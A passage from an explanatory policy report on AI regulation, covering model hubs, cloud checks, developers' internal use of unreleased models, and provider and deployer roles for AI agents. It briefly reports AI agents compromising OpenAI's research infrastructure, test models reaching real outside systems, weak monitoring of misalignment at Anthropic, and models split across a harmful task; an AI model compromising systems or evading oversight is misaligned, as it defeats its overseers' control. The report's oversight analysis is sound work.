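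The hosting exemption may also be narrower where a model contains personal data. A hub that published a model trained to imitate one person's voice might lose the exemption for the same reason the marketplace did in *Russmedia*, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

### How hubs moderate models

Model hubs began moderating before any law specified how they should. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the 4chan forum, used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy for such a case. According to Gorwa and Veale, its chief executive first suggested keeping the model up but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it in one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and this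 model could indeed help researchers detect hate speech.

Gorwa and Veale separate three grounds on which a hub could remove a model:

- what its developer meant it for, which a hub can often tell from the title and description;
- what people have actually done with it, which requires evidence from outside the site;
- what it could do, which requires testing and foresight.

The first approach takes the least effort to apply but is the easiest to evade, because an uploader can write a harmless description. The last approach would catch the most models, including many useful ones. Hugging Face's 2023 policy combined all these approaches, restricting some content for its purpose and other content for its effects.

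Models are also harder to inspect than pictures or posts. One open language model had memorised at least 1% of its training data, and a hub usually can't see that data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce illegal material, hosting the model is much the same as hosting the material. But the hub may learn of the problem only after many people have downloaded the model.

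Nine of the 11 marketplaces compared in November 2023 had a content policy. One of the other two was a peer-to-peer network, which has no central company to receive complaints.

Later evidence suggests that a policy alone is not enough. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, nearly all of them women. Most were on Civitai, a marketplace for image models, although its terms already banned sexual images of real people. Civitai stopped hosting models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from its payment processors. This fits Gorwa and Veale's observation that platforms have mostly changed their moderation under legal, commercial or political pressure.

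### What China and California ask platforms to check

Under China's labelling measures, an app store that reviews a new app must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check the provider's material on labelling. A content platform must check each file's metadata for a hidden label. If a video has one, the platform must tell viewers that AI generated it. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says that AI was involved, the notice must say that the video may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected of being AI-generated.

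The rules on AI companions added duties for app stores in July 2026. Latham & Watkins explain that a store must verify a companion app's safety assessment and filing before listing it. If the store finds violations, it must respond, for example by warning the provider, suspending the service or removing the app. The store checks that the provider has done the required paperwork, much as the Madrid reseller looks for a CE mark, but doesn't have to judge whether the companion is safe. This check helps the authorities enforce their register because an unfiled app loses its easiest route to customers, though a companion that runs on a website avoids it.

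California regulates model hubs directly. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, defines a hosting platform as a website or application from which Californians can download a generative system's source code or weights. From 1 January 2027, such a platform may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't put the required hidden marks in the images, video and audio it makes. The rule has no minimum platform size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. It doesn't cover a cloud service that runs a model without letting anyone download it.

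From the same date, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect such marks and show their contents to users. Camera and phone makers must offer their own marks by 1 January 2028.

The hub's duty has since become much wider. The marking duty originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 appears to have left the hosting rule unchanged, so from January hubs will have to consider image models from hobbyists as well as large companies. Many hobbyists have probably never heard of the law.

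The word "knowingly" protects a hub that doesn't know whether a model adds marks, which gives hubs a reason not to find out. The fines are also modest, at $5,000 per violation, and the clause that counts each day as a new violation covers developers, large platforms and device makers but not hubs. A large platform that broke the law for 30 days could owe $150,000, while a hub that offered one model that adds no marks for as long might owe $5,000. A more basic problem is that even a compliant hub can't ensure that the resulting pictures carry a mark, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove the step that adds it.

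| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 24 | Distributors of high-risk systems | Check the mark and papers; stop selling if there is reason to doubt them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Digital Services Act | Hosts | Act on illegal content once they know of it | 17 February 2024 |
| China's labelling measures | App stores and content platforms | Check labelling; tell viewers about AI content | 1 September 2025 |
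| China's companion rules | App stores | Check safety assessments and filings | 15 July 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Sites offering generative systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that add no hidden marks | 1 January 2027 |

### Customer checks by cloud hosts

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The presidential order that called for this reporting provisionally set the threshold for a large model at 10^26 operations, the figure that state frontier laws now use.

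A cloud host can estimate this from its own records. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 150 days (about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds), each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the customer uses 40% of that capacity:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (1.3 × 10^7) ≈ 10^26 operations

The host therefore knows that the customer could have trained a frontier model, but not necessarily that it did, because running an existing model for millions of users also takes many chips. If the customer had split the work between two hosts, each would have seen only part of it.

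President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate order he signed in January 2021, but the department does not appear to have finalised either part of the proposal. California's vetoed 2024 bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but SB 53 left out this requirement.

Under the AI Act, a cloud host does not take on a regulated role merely because a developer rents its machines. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must protect the physical infrastructure the model runs on. If a cloud host owns the building and employs the guards, the developer has to secure that protection by contract.

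### Should intermediaries do more?

The best argument for giving these firms duties is that there are few of them. Hugging Face hosted more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and one of its ten most downloaded models came from a doctoral student in Brazil. A regulator in Madrid could not realistically pursue every such uploader, but it can write to one hub. Gorwa and Veale call the company a potential chokepoint for this reason. Most developers don't own enough computers to train a frontier model, so a handful of cloud firms would see much of the activity that worries governments.

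But these firms know little about how models are used. A hub can't tell whether someone who downloads a CV-ranking model will use it to hire staff or to study bias. If a hub can be fined for leaving a bad model up but not for taking a good one down, it will remove too many models. Hobbyists and researchers are less able than large companies to contest a removal. Strict rules could also push uploaders towards peer-to-peer networks, where nobody can act on a complaint.

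Intermediary duties therefore seem most reasonable when they involve checking a simple fact that someone else has established, such as a CE mark, a filing number or a customer's identity. Cloud checks are the most promising case, because hosts already measure and bill for computing power. Hubs are poorly placed to judge in advance what a model might do, so it makes more sense to require them to respond to well-founded complaints than to screen every upload. Gorwa and Veale suggest that future rules for hubs could include standards for handling complaints, due process and transparency. The DSA already requires hosts to tell uploaders why they removed something, which would at least let the student in Brazil find out what was wrong with the model.

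## Do these laws cover a developer's use of its own unreleased models?

California, New York and Illinois expressly cover a developer's use of its own unreleased models, but mostly by requiring documents. The EU's AI Act probably covers much of this use, though one step in the argument that it does rests on a recital. China's generative AI rules exclude it, and the UK has no law on it.

A developer can use a model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, and need not release it at all. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one that only the company itself used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly above Mythos 5 overall.

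Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up agent bills of $23,000 a day. These figures show how much OpenAI relies on AI internally, but some of the agents may run on released models, so the figures don't measure its reliance on unreleased ones.

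*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can carry more risk than a public release. Staff may use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also let it change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers, who often find the faults in a released product, never see this version. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training of models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks.

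### Own use under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If developer A builds a coding agent on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, A has put a system into service. This is the strongest step in Pistillo's argument, because the text mentions own use. The meaning of "in the Union" is less clear. If A let only its Californian staff use the agent, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

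Pistillo finds two further ways Article 2 could apply to A. A's Dublin engineers could make A a deployer located in the EU. The Act also covers systems that run elsewhere if someone uses their output in the EU, so A might come under it by sending the Californian agent's research results to Dublin.

But if the agent is covered only as a system, A would owe few duties for it beyond supporting AI literacy, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties that matter here, such as assessing systemic risk and protecting the model from theft, belong to providers of general-purpose models. Article 2 applies those duties when a provider places a model on the market, but it does not mention putting a model into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.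 A could therefore argue that the Act covers its agent but not the model inside it.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools and access to the company's computers before it can do much research, so most serious internal use involves such a system. Pistillo finds this reading more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include any use in the provider's own business, which would erase most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". But the rule appears only in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and a critic could argue that Article 2 left models out on purpose.

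The recital also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply if a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to summarise A's meetings would qualify. Using one to write the training code for A's next commercial product probably would not, though A could argue that its engineers would have managed without it, only more slowly. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This seems to rule out the exception for most frontier developers, unless "relevant" means only the duties that follow an ordinary release.

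The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give some support for coverage because, as Pistillo points out, their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include using it "for internal processes". But the Commission presumably did not mean to remove the exception in Recital 97, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. On balance, the argument for coverage is stronger, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

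The Act's coverage is clearer if A uses the same model to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin. From December 2027, A would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and the exception would not apply because the ranking affects applicants' rights. The Act covers A's research agent less clearly, although that agent could do far more damage.

### The exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that A also intends to sell would not qualify. The answer is less clear for a system that A designs only for research but builds on a general model. Because the exemption refers to systems "or" models, Pistillo thinks one might be exempt without the other.

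The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research happens in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would count as scientific research, but using a model to make A's chips train its next product faster would not.

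This comparison is more useful for judging purpose than scale, since physicists at the Large Hadron Collider also do science on an enormous scale. The GDPR's recitals count technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission could adopt a broader definition. Even under a broader definition, A would have to show that research was the model's only purpose, which is difficult if the results go into products.

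Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Pistillo interprets the exemption as covering only the period before any use, inside or outside the company. That fits the text, since putting a system into service includes the developer's own use of it. But the Act doesn't specify when testing a coding agent on real work becomes using it.

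### Life-cycle duties in the Code of Practice

Model providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, approved in 2025. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and may continue to develop or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must consider whether the model could automate AI research, and their reports to the AI Office must describe the model's use in developing other models.

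If A later sells a model, these duties also cover the earlier months when only A's staff used it. The Code covers a model that A never sells only if the Act already does, because signing the Code does not widen the Act's scope.

Kwon and Casper point out that a provider does not have to submit the detailed report on a model until it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, they expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. If internal use counts as placing on the market under Recital 97, the detailed report should arguably be due then too, but a developer that rejects this reading would not send one.

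### Internal-use clauses in the state laws

California's SB 53 deals with internal use directly. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The framework must also explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

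The law doesn't define "extensively". Suppose A lets 20 engineers try a new model for two weeks, then gives it to 500, and finally leaves it to run experiments overnight. A could reasonably say that extensive use begins at any of these stages. It could also specify a clear threshold in its framework, such as the first unsupervised training run, and the state could then hold A to it. But nothing requires A to be that precise.

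The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and notifies the office in writing, according to the text archived by AGORA. The law sets no minimum number of assessments. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need to know. Like incident reports, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, but the state's annual reports will cover incidents and not these summaries.

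A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to someone else, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state confidentially, although Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes them as part of the published report.

New York's clauses are nearly identical, according to Kwon and Casper, and also leave "extensively" undefined. They apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The state will publish a list of registered developers and can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without registering. New York can learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which unreleased models they have.

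Starting in 2028, when its annual audits begin, Illinois will also require frameworks to cover internal use. The auditor will have a legal right to see material on that use, whereas California and New York rely mainly on what the company tells them.

The duty to report critical safety incidents applies in all three states whether or not the developer has released the model. California's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the narrow definition of an incident still applies, so OpenAI's shutdown in July would probably be reportable only if the agents had injured someone or deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

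### China, South Korea and the UK

China's Interim Measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a developer that uses generative AI only in-house. South Korea's duties for the largest models fall on firms that develop and provide AI, so a developer that doesn't provide its model to anyone else could argue that it has none of these duties. No UK statute requires a developer to report internal use or assess its risks, and the AI Security Institute's testing is voluntary.

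### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. They found three gaps in all four.

The rules either don't clearly cover developers' internal use of their models or leave a crucial term, such as "extensively", undefined. The federal bill would require developers to cooperate with government evaluators, but its ban on non-compliant models would apply only when a model left the developer's custody.

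Fixed assessments cause the second gap, because internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change may seem too small to report, but by March the model can do much more than it could in January. The EU ties reassessment to material changes instead of dates, but the provider decides which changes are material.

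The third gap is a lack of information. A regulator can demand documents from a company that the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the law covers the company. Customers' complaints often alert regulators to problems with released products. An internal model has no customers to complain, so an employee may have to report the problem.

The table updates their findings and adds Illinois, which passed its law after they wrote.

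| | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code) | Probably, if the model runs in a system used in the EU | After changes that the provider considers material | The framework and serious incidents; since August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate covered models |
| California | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Yearly framework review; summaries every three months by default | Confidential summaries, and incidents within 15 days |
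| New York (from 2027) | Yes, with the same undefined term and a link to the state | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Yearly audit | A register, incidents within 72 hours, and an auditor with access to unredacted documents |
| Federal bill (not law) | Partly; its ban applies only on release | Yearly plan updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

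Illinois narrows the information gap most, but a yearly audit is still a fixed assessment.

### What could outsiders verify at Anthropic?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has tested how much an outsider can learn. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

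The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. California receives only summaries that the company writes, so it is likely to know less than the reviewers did.

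Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The next reviews appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

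METR also estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has. Well-informed people disagree about whether the threshold has been met, so a state official with a short summary could hardly settle the question.

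Outside access can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and disclosed three in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

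All this access depends on Anthropic's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

### The case against covering internal use

Developers try out many versions of a model and never put most of them to lasting use. If a developer had to file paperwork before its staff could use each version, it would run fewer experiments, including ones meant to make models safer. The state laws limit this burden by applying their internal-use clauses only to large companies with very large models. A stricter rule, such as requiring government approval before any internal use, would be much harder to justify.

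Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If hackers stole such details from a state office, the disclosure rule would have helped rivals build the same systems sooner. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have solved similar problems. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies show regulators their trial plans and results in confidence. On-site reading, which Illinois allows for its audits, would also reduce the risk of leaks.

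It is also hard to say when testing ends. An agent that fixes A's code is doing useful work, but A's engineers are also learning about its faults. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could start when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. These criteria address the real danger, but an outside regulator would struggle to check whether a company meets them. Alternatively, they suggest that duties could start when the total computing a company uses to run a model passes a set limit.

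Suppose A's model has 500 billion weights, and running it takes about two operations per weight for each token. If 2,000 employees each use 100 million tokens a day, the daily total is:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 2,000 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^23 operations

A would reach a limit of 10^25 operations after 50 days. A regulator could check this figure against A's computing records without learning what the model was working on. But operations used to summarise old emails would count the same as those used to design a new model, and a few risky experiments might stay far below the limit. Such a limit would therefore work better as a trigger for notifying the regulator than as a measure of danger.

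Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. A company that holds back its best internal model may fall behind competitors that do not, so a duty on every large developer would make caution less of a disadvantage. Confidential notice and inspection seem a reasonable place to start, since they would let regulators learn about a model early without making researchers wait for permission.

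## Who is the provider and who the deployer of an AI agent?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI agent is usually the firm that markets it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it for work. The roles become uncertain when the user adds tools from other firms or gives the agent a job that its vendor ruled out.

The Act doesn't define agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues consider the omission deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

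### Why agents strain the definitions

A typical agent combines a general-purpose model with an orchestration program, which passes the user's goal to the model, carries out the steps the model chooses and returns the results to it. The agent also needs tools, such as email, a database or a search engine. Some agents hand part of the work to other agents. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser that combines four specialised agents, each with its own model. One analyses data, one analyses trades, one carries out trades and one evaluates risk. An agent may also choose a web service while working, and the owner of that service may never learn what the agent used it for.

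*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries when they go on sale, fairly stable risks afterwards, and a distinct role for each party. A CV-ranking tool roughly fits this description. But an office agent can book flights in the morning and sort job applications in the afternoon without anyone changing its software. Its risks also depend on its tools and permissions, which the customer often chooses.

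### An office agent ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules for hiring apply, vendor V sells an office agent that runs on developer A's model. Employer C sets up the agent on V's platform, writes its standing instructions and lets it read C's email and shared folders. C also adds a document reader, which it buys from supplier R under a contract, and a search service from supplier S, which the agent calls over the internet on S's standard terms. A manager at C then tells the agent to read 200 job applications, look up the applicants online and list the best 20.

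A is the provider of a general-purpose model throughout, and V is the provider of the agent it sells. V's duties depend mainly on whether the agent is high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

V can't settle the matter with one line in its terms of service, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. If V presents the agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. The agent would then be high-risk from the start, even if most customers only use it to book flights. If V's terms forbid using the agent for hiring but its website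 shows a recruiter sorting CVs with it, the exclusion fails.

In that case V is the provider of a high-risk system and C is its deployer before the manager types anything. C could still become the provider by adding tools that affect compliance and that V's conformity assessment did not allow for. V's platform is designed for adding tools, so V would be wise to specify which kinds it has assessed.

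Now suppose V rules out the agent's use in hiring in all its materials. The agent is then not high-risk, and the manager's request falls outside its intended purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), C becomes the provider if it changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Slaughter and May left open whether one typed request can change the purpose in this way.

There is a good argument that it can. C, acting through its manager, has decided to use the agent for hiring, and the 200 applicants face much the same risk as from a specialised tool. But the Act defines purpose by what a provider specifies in its materials, and the manager has written no such materials and changed no software. The European Commission also expects a provider to assess the intended use and meet the high-risk requirements before putting the system into service, so C would have to complete a conformity assessment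 before the manager submitted the request.

A single request therefore seems a weak basis for making C a provider. But if C saves the ranking instructions and tells its recruiters to use them for every vacancy, it has specified a new purpose, much as a vendor would. C would then probably be both provider and deployer.

C might even have been a provider from the time it set up the agent, if choosing tools and writing instructions counts as developing a new system for its own use. Choosing options from V's menus looks more like using V's product. But if C's engineers wrote their own orchestration program around A's model, C would be the agent's provider and V would not be involved.

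| Step | If V presents the agent as fit for any office work | If V consistently rules out hiring |
|---|---|---|
| V starts selling the agent | V is the provider of a high-risk system | V is the provider of an ordinary system |
| C sets it up and adds two tools | C is the deployer, unless the tools amount to a substantial modification | C is the deployer of an ordinary system |
| The manager asks for one ranking | No change | Unclear whether C becomes the provider |
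| C makes the ranking routine | No change | C is probably both provider and deployer |
| Someone needs agreements with R and S | V needs them, but only C deals with R and S | C needs them, if it is the provider |

C can't avoid the high-risk rules by letting the manager make the final choice. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change what a system is for, and a ranking counts as evaluating candidates if it appreciably influences the decision.

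### When several systems count as one

R's document reader would probably count as part of the same AI system as the hiring agent, because it supplies the text that the agent ranks. R might argue that the reader only turns files into text and has nothing to do with hiring. On its own, the reader could qualify for the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. But the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It extends this principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part stays outside the combined system only if it is separable and does not feed or structure outputs that influence the decision.

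Under this rule, a vendor can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a hiring tool into five harmless-looking modules. But the rule only determines whether the combination is high-risk, not who its provider is. The European Commission left that question to its promised guidelines on Article 25. It had apparently not adopted the final high-risk guidelines by early December 2026, and even those will not be binding.

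### What must tool suppliers tell the provider?

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any firm that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

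If C has become the provider, it needs agreements with R and S, and may need one with V. Because V ruled out high-risk uses, it has no duty to help C under Article 25(2). But Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) has no comparable exception. Article 25(4), read literally, might require V to help because V supplies an AI system that C uses for hiring.

The search service is the hardest case. S may have millions of users and no idea that C's agent is looking up job applicants. Even if the service is free of charge, it probably isn't open source, so the exemption would not apply. C is unlikely to persuade S to negotiate a special agreement.

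Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each of them would then collect what it needed from its own suppliers. Suppose a hiring system combines agents from five firms, each of which relies on one outside model and three outside tools. If the provider had to deal with everyone, it would need 25 agreements:

5 + (5 × 4) = 25

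If ten providers built hiring systems on the same five agents, they would need 250 agreements in all. Under Schnurr's approach, each provider would sign five, and the five firms would rely on 20 agreements with their own suppliers:

(10 × 5) + 20 = 70

Many of those 70 would be contracts the firms already had. Recital 88 of the Act gives this approach some support, because it refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which hardly describes a website that an agent finds for itself. But Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the high-risk provider, so Schnurr accepts that the duties further up the chain need more guidance. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which supply such components and could benefit from narrower duties.

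Schnurr's limit would leave C with little help. R's contract covers office documents in general, so R might owe nothing for the hiring use, and S would owe nothing. Suppose the search service returns a news story about a criminal with the same name as applicant D, and the agent moves D down the list. C could not require S to explain why that story came first. However, requiring every search company to document its engine for every hiring agent would be disproportionate. It seems fairer to make the provider turn off any tool that it can't test or get adequate information about.

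Schnurr also suggests that the more a supplier's component affects the system's risks, the more questions the supplier should have to answer. So A, whose model compares the applicants, would have to explain more than R, whose reader only extracts text.

### When agents from different firms interact

Suppose V's agent, which C uses, also delegates background checks to another company's agent. V's agent marks D down for a two-year gap in employment, and the other agent flags the same gap as a risk. D loses points twice, although each agent worked as its provider intended. The Commission would probably treat the two agents as one high-risk system, but neither provider designed the combination, and C may not know that the gap counted twice.

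*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* is a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila by Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI. Nugteren welcomes the Commission's approach but finds a gap in it. The combined-system rule applies only if the parts together serve a listed high-risk purpose. Thousands of shopping and pricing agents from different firms could destabilise a market without any single combination of them having such a purpose. Nugteren accepts that other laws may handle some of these problems better, such as competition law for agents that collude.

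Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, but in under 3% when used separately. The experiment was about how a malicious user could divide a harmful task between models. It therefore shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, but it does not measure how often agents cause harm together by accident.

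It can also be hard to tell whose agent failed. Nugteren reports a 2025 study in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the faulty step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of them. Newer models may do better, but a provider that can see only its own logs has less information than those experts had. The EU also splits serious incident reports between the AI Office and national authorities, so each may see only part of what happened.

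### Do the Act's roles still work?

Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers agents and that providers mainly need to work out how to comply. They say an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, so an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk like any other hiring tool. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is practical for a recruitment agent, but V could hardly list everything that its customers' staff might ask an office agent to do.

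*Regulating AI Agents* is more pessimistic about the Act. It describes tool suppliers as perhaps the hardest problem, because they are neither model providers nor system providers and the Act relies mainly on contracts to govern them. Schnurr has the opposite concern, that duties could spread too far into the market for ordinary digital services. The article also argues that providers must design ways for people to oversee an agent, but that the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement complex oversight measures. This may understate the deployer's duties, since C must follow the instructions for use and V can include those measures in the instructions.

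A 2025 report on agents by The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the EU's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The report shares an author with *Regulating AI Agents*. Nannini and colleagues quote this conclusion but are somewhat more hopeful, because the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is. It is too early to know who is right, because only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

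The sources also disagree about whether autonomy alone should make an agent high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by their use, as the Act does. Nugteren reports that The Future Society thinks autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify adding to the list of high-risk uses. Nugteren wants the Commission to consider this, but would look at whether an agent can start actions long after the original instruction and how sensitive its tools are, for example whether it can move money or only search the web.

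An autonomy test would settle the status of V's agent before anyone asked it to rank applicants. But it could impose the full high-risk rules even on an agent that reorders printer paper. Nugteren's focus on sensitive tools would avoid some of these cases.

Commentators agree more about agents that change as they learn. Suppose V's agent remembers the manager's past choices and starts to favour applicants who live near the office. If V did not plan for this learning and it affects compliance, someone may have become the provider of a substantially modified system without deciding to change anything. Nugteren calls for guidance on when learning counts as a modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

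### Singapore, South Korea and California

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary, so C would face no penalty under it for ignoring its recommendations. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide when a person must approve its actions. Under this approach, C would decide whether the agent could open the applications folder before considering whether C was a provider or a deployer. Nugteren notes that, according to the framework, one agent's mistakes can also spread quickly to other agents.

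South Korea's AI Basic Act has no separate role for agents, so V would be an operator and C probably only a user, even after C adds tools and makes the ranking routine. The media regulator's planned user-protection law is also meant to guarantee users control over agents, according to 서's report.

Under California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If D sued over the ranking in California, neither V nor C could escape liability by saying that the agent chose to search for D's name on its own. They could still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law does not set how much V or C should pay, and it does not require either of them to test the agent.

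### Would new roles or duties help?

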